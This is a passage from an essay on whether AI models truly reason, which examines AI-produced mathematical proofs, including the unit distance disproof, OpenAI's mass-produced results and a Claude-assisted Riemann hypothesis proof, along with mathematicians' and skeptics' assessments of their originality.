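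In a more moderate version of this view, models can build new procedures, but they need far more preparation than people and often fail to use what they have found. This version holds up better, and the results on Witness and *PotARCin* support it, although they come from models older than Astra. These results don't refute Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval either, but only because it is too vague to test against them.

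## What AI-made mathematical proofs show

Doubts about the ARC-AGI-3 games are mainly about whether a model had practiced on something similar. There is less reason for that doubt with an open mathematical problem, because no training text contains its solution unless someone had already solved it unnoticed. Barring that, a model that solves the problem has not simply recalled the answer. But it could have combined known techniques in a new way, tried so many approaches that one happened to work, or had a new idea.

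The unit distance problem is a good case for telling reasoning apart from the retrieval of learned skills. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says an OpenAI model solved it with no human help beyond being given the problem. He and eight other mathematicians then published a detailed study of the proof.

### A question about points in the plane

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

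Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance in the grid. A point in a large grid has four neighbors at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5. Four lie five steps away in a straight line, and eight lie three steps one way and four steps at a right angle. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1. Each pair joins two points, so there are about 6n pairs. At distance √1105, each point has 32 neighbors, which gives about 16n pairs.

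In larger grids, a point can have more neighbors at the same distance, but the number of neighbors grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and for decades most experts agreed. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, soon showed that the exponent can be larger than 1.014. With an exponent this close to 1, the new arrangements beat the grid only when the number of points is enormous.

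### How the proof works

Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system, called the Gaussian integers, some primes break into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). A neighbor at distance 5 corresponds to a product of these two factors, the first one squared, or the second one squared. Rotating each of these three products by quarter turns gives four neighbors, for a total of twelve.

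The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes breaks into a pair of factors. Taking one factor from each pair gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 products, and rotating these by quarter turns gives 32 neighbors. Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbors but also increases the distance, so the grid has to be larger.

Erdős used more primes in a fixed number system, while the new proof uses larger and larger number systems with a fixed set of primes. A suitable prime that breaks into one pair of factors in the Gaussian integers breaks into f pairs in a system f times as large, which gives at least 2<sup>f</sup> products. The numbers in such a system form a regular lattice in a many-dimensional space, and projecting part of the lattice onto the plane gives the arrangement of points. The proof uses systems in which a number with length 1 in one projection has length 1 in all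 of them.

The number of points also grows exponentially with f. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1000<sup>f</sup> points, each with 2<sup>f</sup> neighbors at distance 1. When f is 10, there are 10³⁰ points with 1,024 neighbors each. When f is 20, there are 10⁶⁰ points with about a million neighbors each. If n is the number of points, each point always has about n<sup>0.1</sup> neighbors, the kind of growth that Erdős thought impossible.

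This can fail because numbers in a larger system may factor into primes in more than one way. The class number measures how far a system departs from unique factorization, and the proof has to divide the number of products by it. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of systems whose class numbers do not grow too fast. It gets them from infinite class field towers, which Golod and Shafarevich constructed.

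### Which parts were new

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplified the proof and traced its parts through the literature. Number theorists already knew the towers well and had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout them. Researchers in coding theory had used lattices built from such towers. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to produce one special number, where the new proof produces many. Using other number systems to approach the problem also had some precedent. The main novelty was letting the number system grow without limit in a problem about the plane, and combining the known parts with that step.

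The model probably remembered many of these parts. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, points out that its paper did not properly cite closely related work. If a person had left out those references, she would assume the person had found the ideas independently, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of the earlier work.

The nine disagree about how original the result is. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he saw that the construction was a natural, though difficult, generalization of the grid. He thinks people missed it because finding it meant spending a long time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove something Erdős believed, expecting other number systems to help, and knowing the relevant theory. Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's counterexample, but nobody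 had a reason to bring them together.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another hint, which came from Will Sawin, would be to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

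A short hint can still be hard to find. Sawin explains that replacing the Gaussian integers with any larger fixed system gives Erdős's old bound again. Nothing in that result suggests that the choice of system matters, so there is no obvious reason to try a series of them. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample himself, had thought of letting the systems grow but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail. He warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

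Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit, saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He bases this partly on the model's chain of thought, where it spent most of its effort trying to find a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and once it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically.

That describes a wide but not blind search. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it software to search through proof strategies. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports a more organized search, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the same problem without internet access. Its harness carried partial results and failed attempts forward through 15 rounds, and the resulting draft contained the central structure of OpenAI's solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was available two months before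 OpenAI's announcement, so its training data probably did not include the solution. But the researchers knew by then that the conjecture was false, and if they asked the model for a counterexample, they gave it Gowers's first hint.

The result is therefore best described as a new combination of known techniques, which the model found by trying many ideas. Sawin explains why people had no reason to let the number systems grow, and whether that step counts as a new idea depends on how much weight one gives to this explanation.

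### Hundreds of other problems

A single success provides little information about how often a model fails. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and frequent coauthor of Gary Marcus, raised this objection in August 2026, after OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten major problems. He wanted to know how many problems Astra had attempted.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 math problems and, on October 6, posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model usually received just one prompt per problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. The others were mostly solutions of special cases.

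Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If one draft of a proof takes 10,000 tokens, the model could have written at most 2,000 drafts per result. But there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five techniques from a list of a thousand. A model that combined techniques at random would almost never find the right ones, so this model must have been good at judging which were worth trying.

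In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized a favorite technique of his, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The technique, borrowed from the field of ergodic theory, replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. The technique came from the literature, but the model found that it applied to both problems.

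Recent counts do not support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might take more patience than insight. In August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) noted that nearly all of the most famous results by language models were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) later ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%.

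Gowers had already doubted that counterexamples were the right category. He proposed that models do best when success comes from trying many fairly ordinary ideas until one works, while people are still better at digging into a problem until they find a surprising conceptual argument. Trying many ideas can also lead to a proof that a statement is true, so djbinder's count does not test this explanation.

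### Where the ideas for the Riemann hypothesis came from

In November, AI produced proofs of two much more famous statements. One was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose. His remark is weak evidence that the ideas were new, because he runs an AI company and doesn't describe the tools.

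Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He announced the proof on November 20. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account of the work.

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which proves a similar statement about systems that behave like polynomials. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated zero. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

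Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas, one of which he calls new and shocking, in a simplified setting. He then guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. There Claude proposed a long chain of theta lifts, which are known operations for carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift was meant to imitate one repetition of a zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

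Alpöge's part in the work makes it harder to say what Claude could have done alone. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares Alpöge and Claude to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. AI may also have supplied part of the starting point, because Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's October 6 announcement of a result related to Stepanov's method.

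The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the number theorist Ana Caraiani sees the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. This is compatible with Alpöge's account, in which Claude came up with the plan to chain together so many theta lifts, which people had created.

### The argument from checkable answers

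Skeptics now mostly accept the proofs and argue about what they imply for other subjects. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus argues that mathematics is a special case because software can check the answers and developers can easily generate huge numbers of training problems whose answers are certain to be correct. The same is true of programming, but nobody can check a military strategy this way or simulate the whole open-ended world. Marcus accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. His example is IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but failed as a tool for treating cancer.

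Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to be transformative. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly distinguishes fields that rely on deduction from those that rely on experiment. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That failure is weak evidence, because physicists have not found such a theory either.

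Marcus is right that success in mathematics does not guarantee success elsewhere. But his argument is about how models acquired the ability and how far it extends, and it does not show that they retrieve their proofs. Students also learn mathematics from exercises with known answers, and a student who later proves a new theorem has still reasoned.

The timing of the checking also matters, because software that tested every step while the model worked could be partly responsible for the result. For the unit distance proof, Sébastien Bubeck denied that the model had used the proof checker Lean, and mathematicians checked the argument only after it was complete. Rewards for correct answers during training may well explain how the model became so good, but they could not have specified which techniques to combine for this problem.

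Subbarao Kambhampati's explanation has a similar difficulty. He told Quanta Magazine that a model can imitate the steps it has seen in training, "stitching together" a plausible result that someone or something can then verify. This may accurately describe the unit distance proof, but joining learned pieces to fit a new problem is reasoning in François Chollet's stronger sense. Kambhampati can still call it approximate retrieval, since each piece resembles something in the training text. But the way the pieces fit together did not come from that text, and finding it was the hard part. The model also had to choose the techniques itself, unlike the models in most controlled tests of composition.

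### Connecting fields and creating new ones

Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos of 3Blue1Brown, described two kinds of mathematical progress to Patel before the Riemann hypothesis was settled. One is noticing a link between existing fields. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis concerns. Dyson recognized it from the study of random matrices, which physicists use to describe the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model that knows both fields should be able to find such a link without a chance conversation.

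The other kind is what Sanderson calls building a new mountain. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but its proof connects two large theories, those of elliptic curves and modular forms. Mathematicians had to develop both before anyone could ask the question that links them. Sanderson thought creating such a theory would take an ability that models had not shown.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and a coauthor made the same distinction in August in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026). They wrote that models were very strong at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building deep new theory. They still counted choosing the right direction and recognizing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, and they guessed that models would learn to build theories sooner rather than later.

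Marcus likewise wrote that Astra's ten results in August contained no new theory and no new techniques. By contrast, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that all 372 of the October results contain clever new ideas. Both may be right, because a proof can contain a clever new step without founding a theory. The Riemann proof, as Alpöge and Caraiani describe it, also seems to connect existing theories more than it creates a new one. As mathematicians study it, though, an idea such as the long chain of theta lifts might turn out to be the start of a theory.

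Sanderson and Patel also discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile. Training can reward a model for a proof as soon as a program has checked it, but nobody can score a new definition that way. Mathematics therefore includes both checkable and open-ended work, and models may improve more slowly at creating concepts than at proving theorems.

Models that never create a major theory could still be reasoning. Sanderson says the ideas behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem build on centuries of work. Most of the mathematicians who did that work solved problems with concepts they had learned from others, and nobody doubts that they were reasoning.
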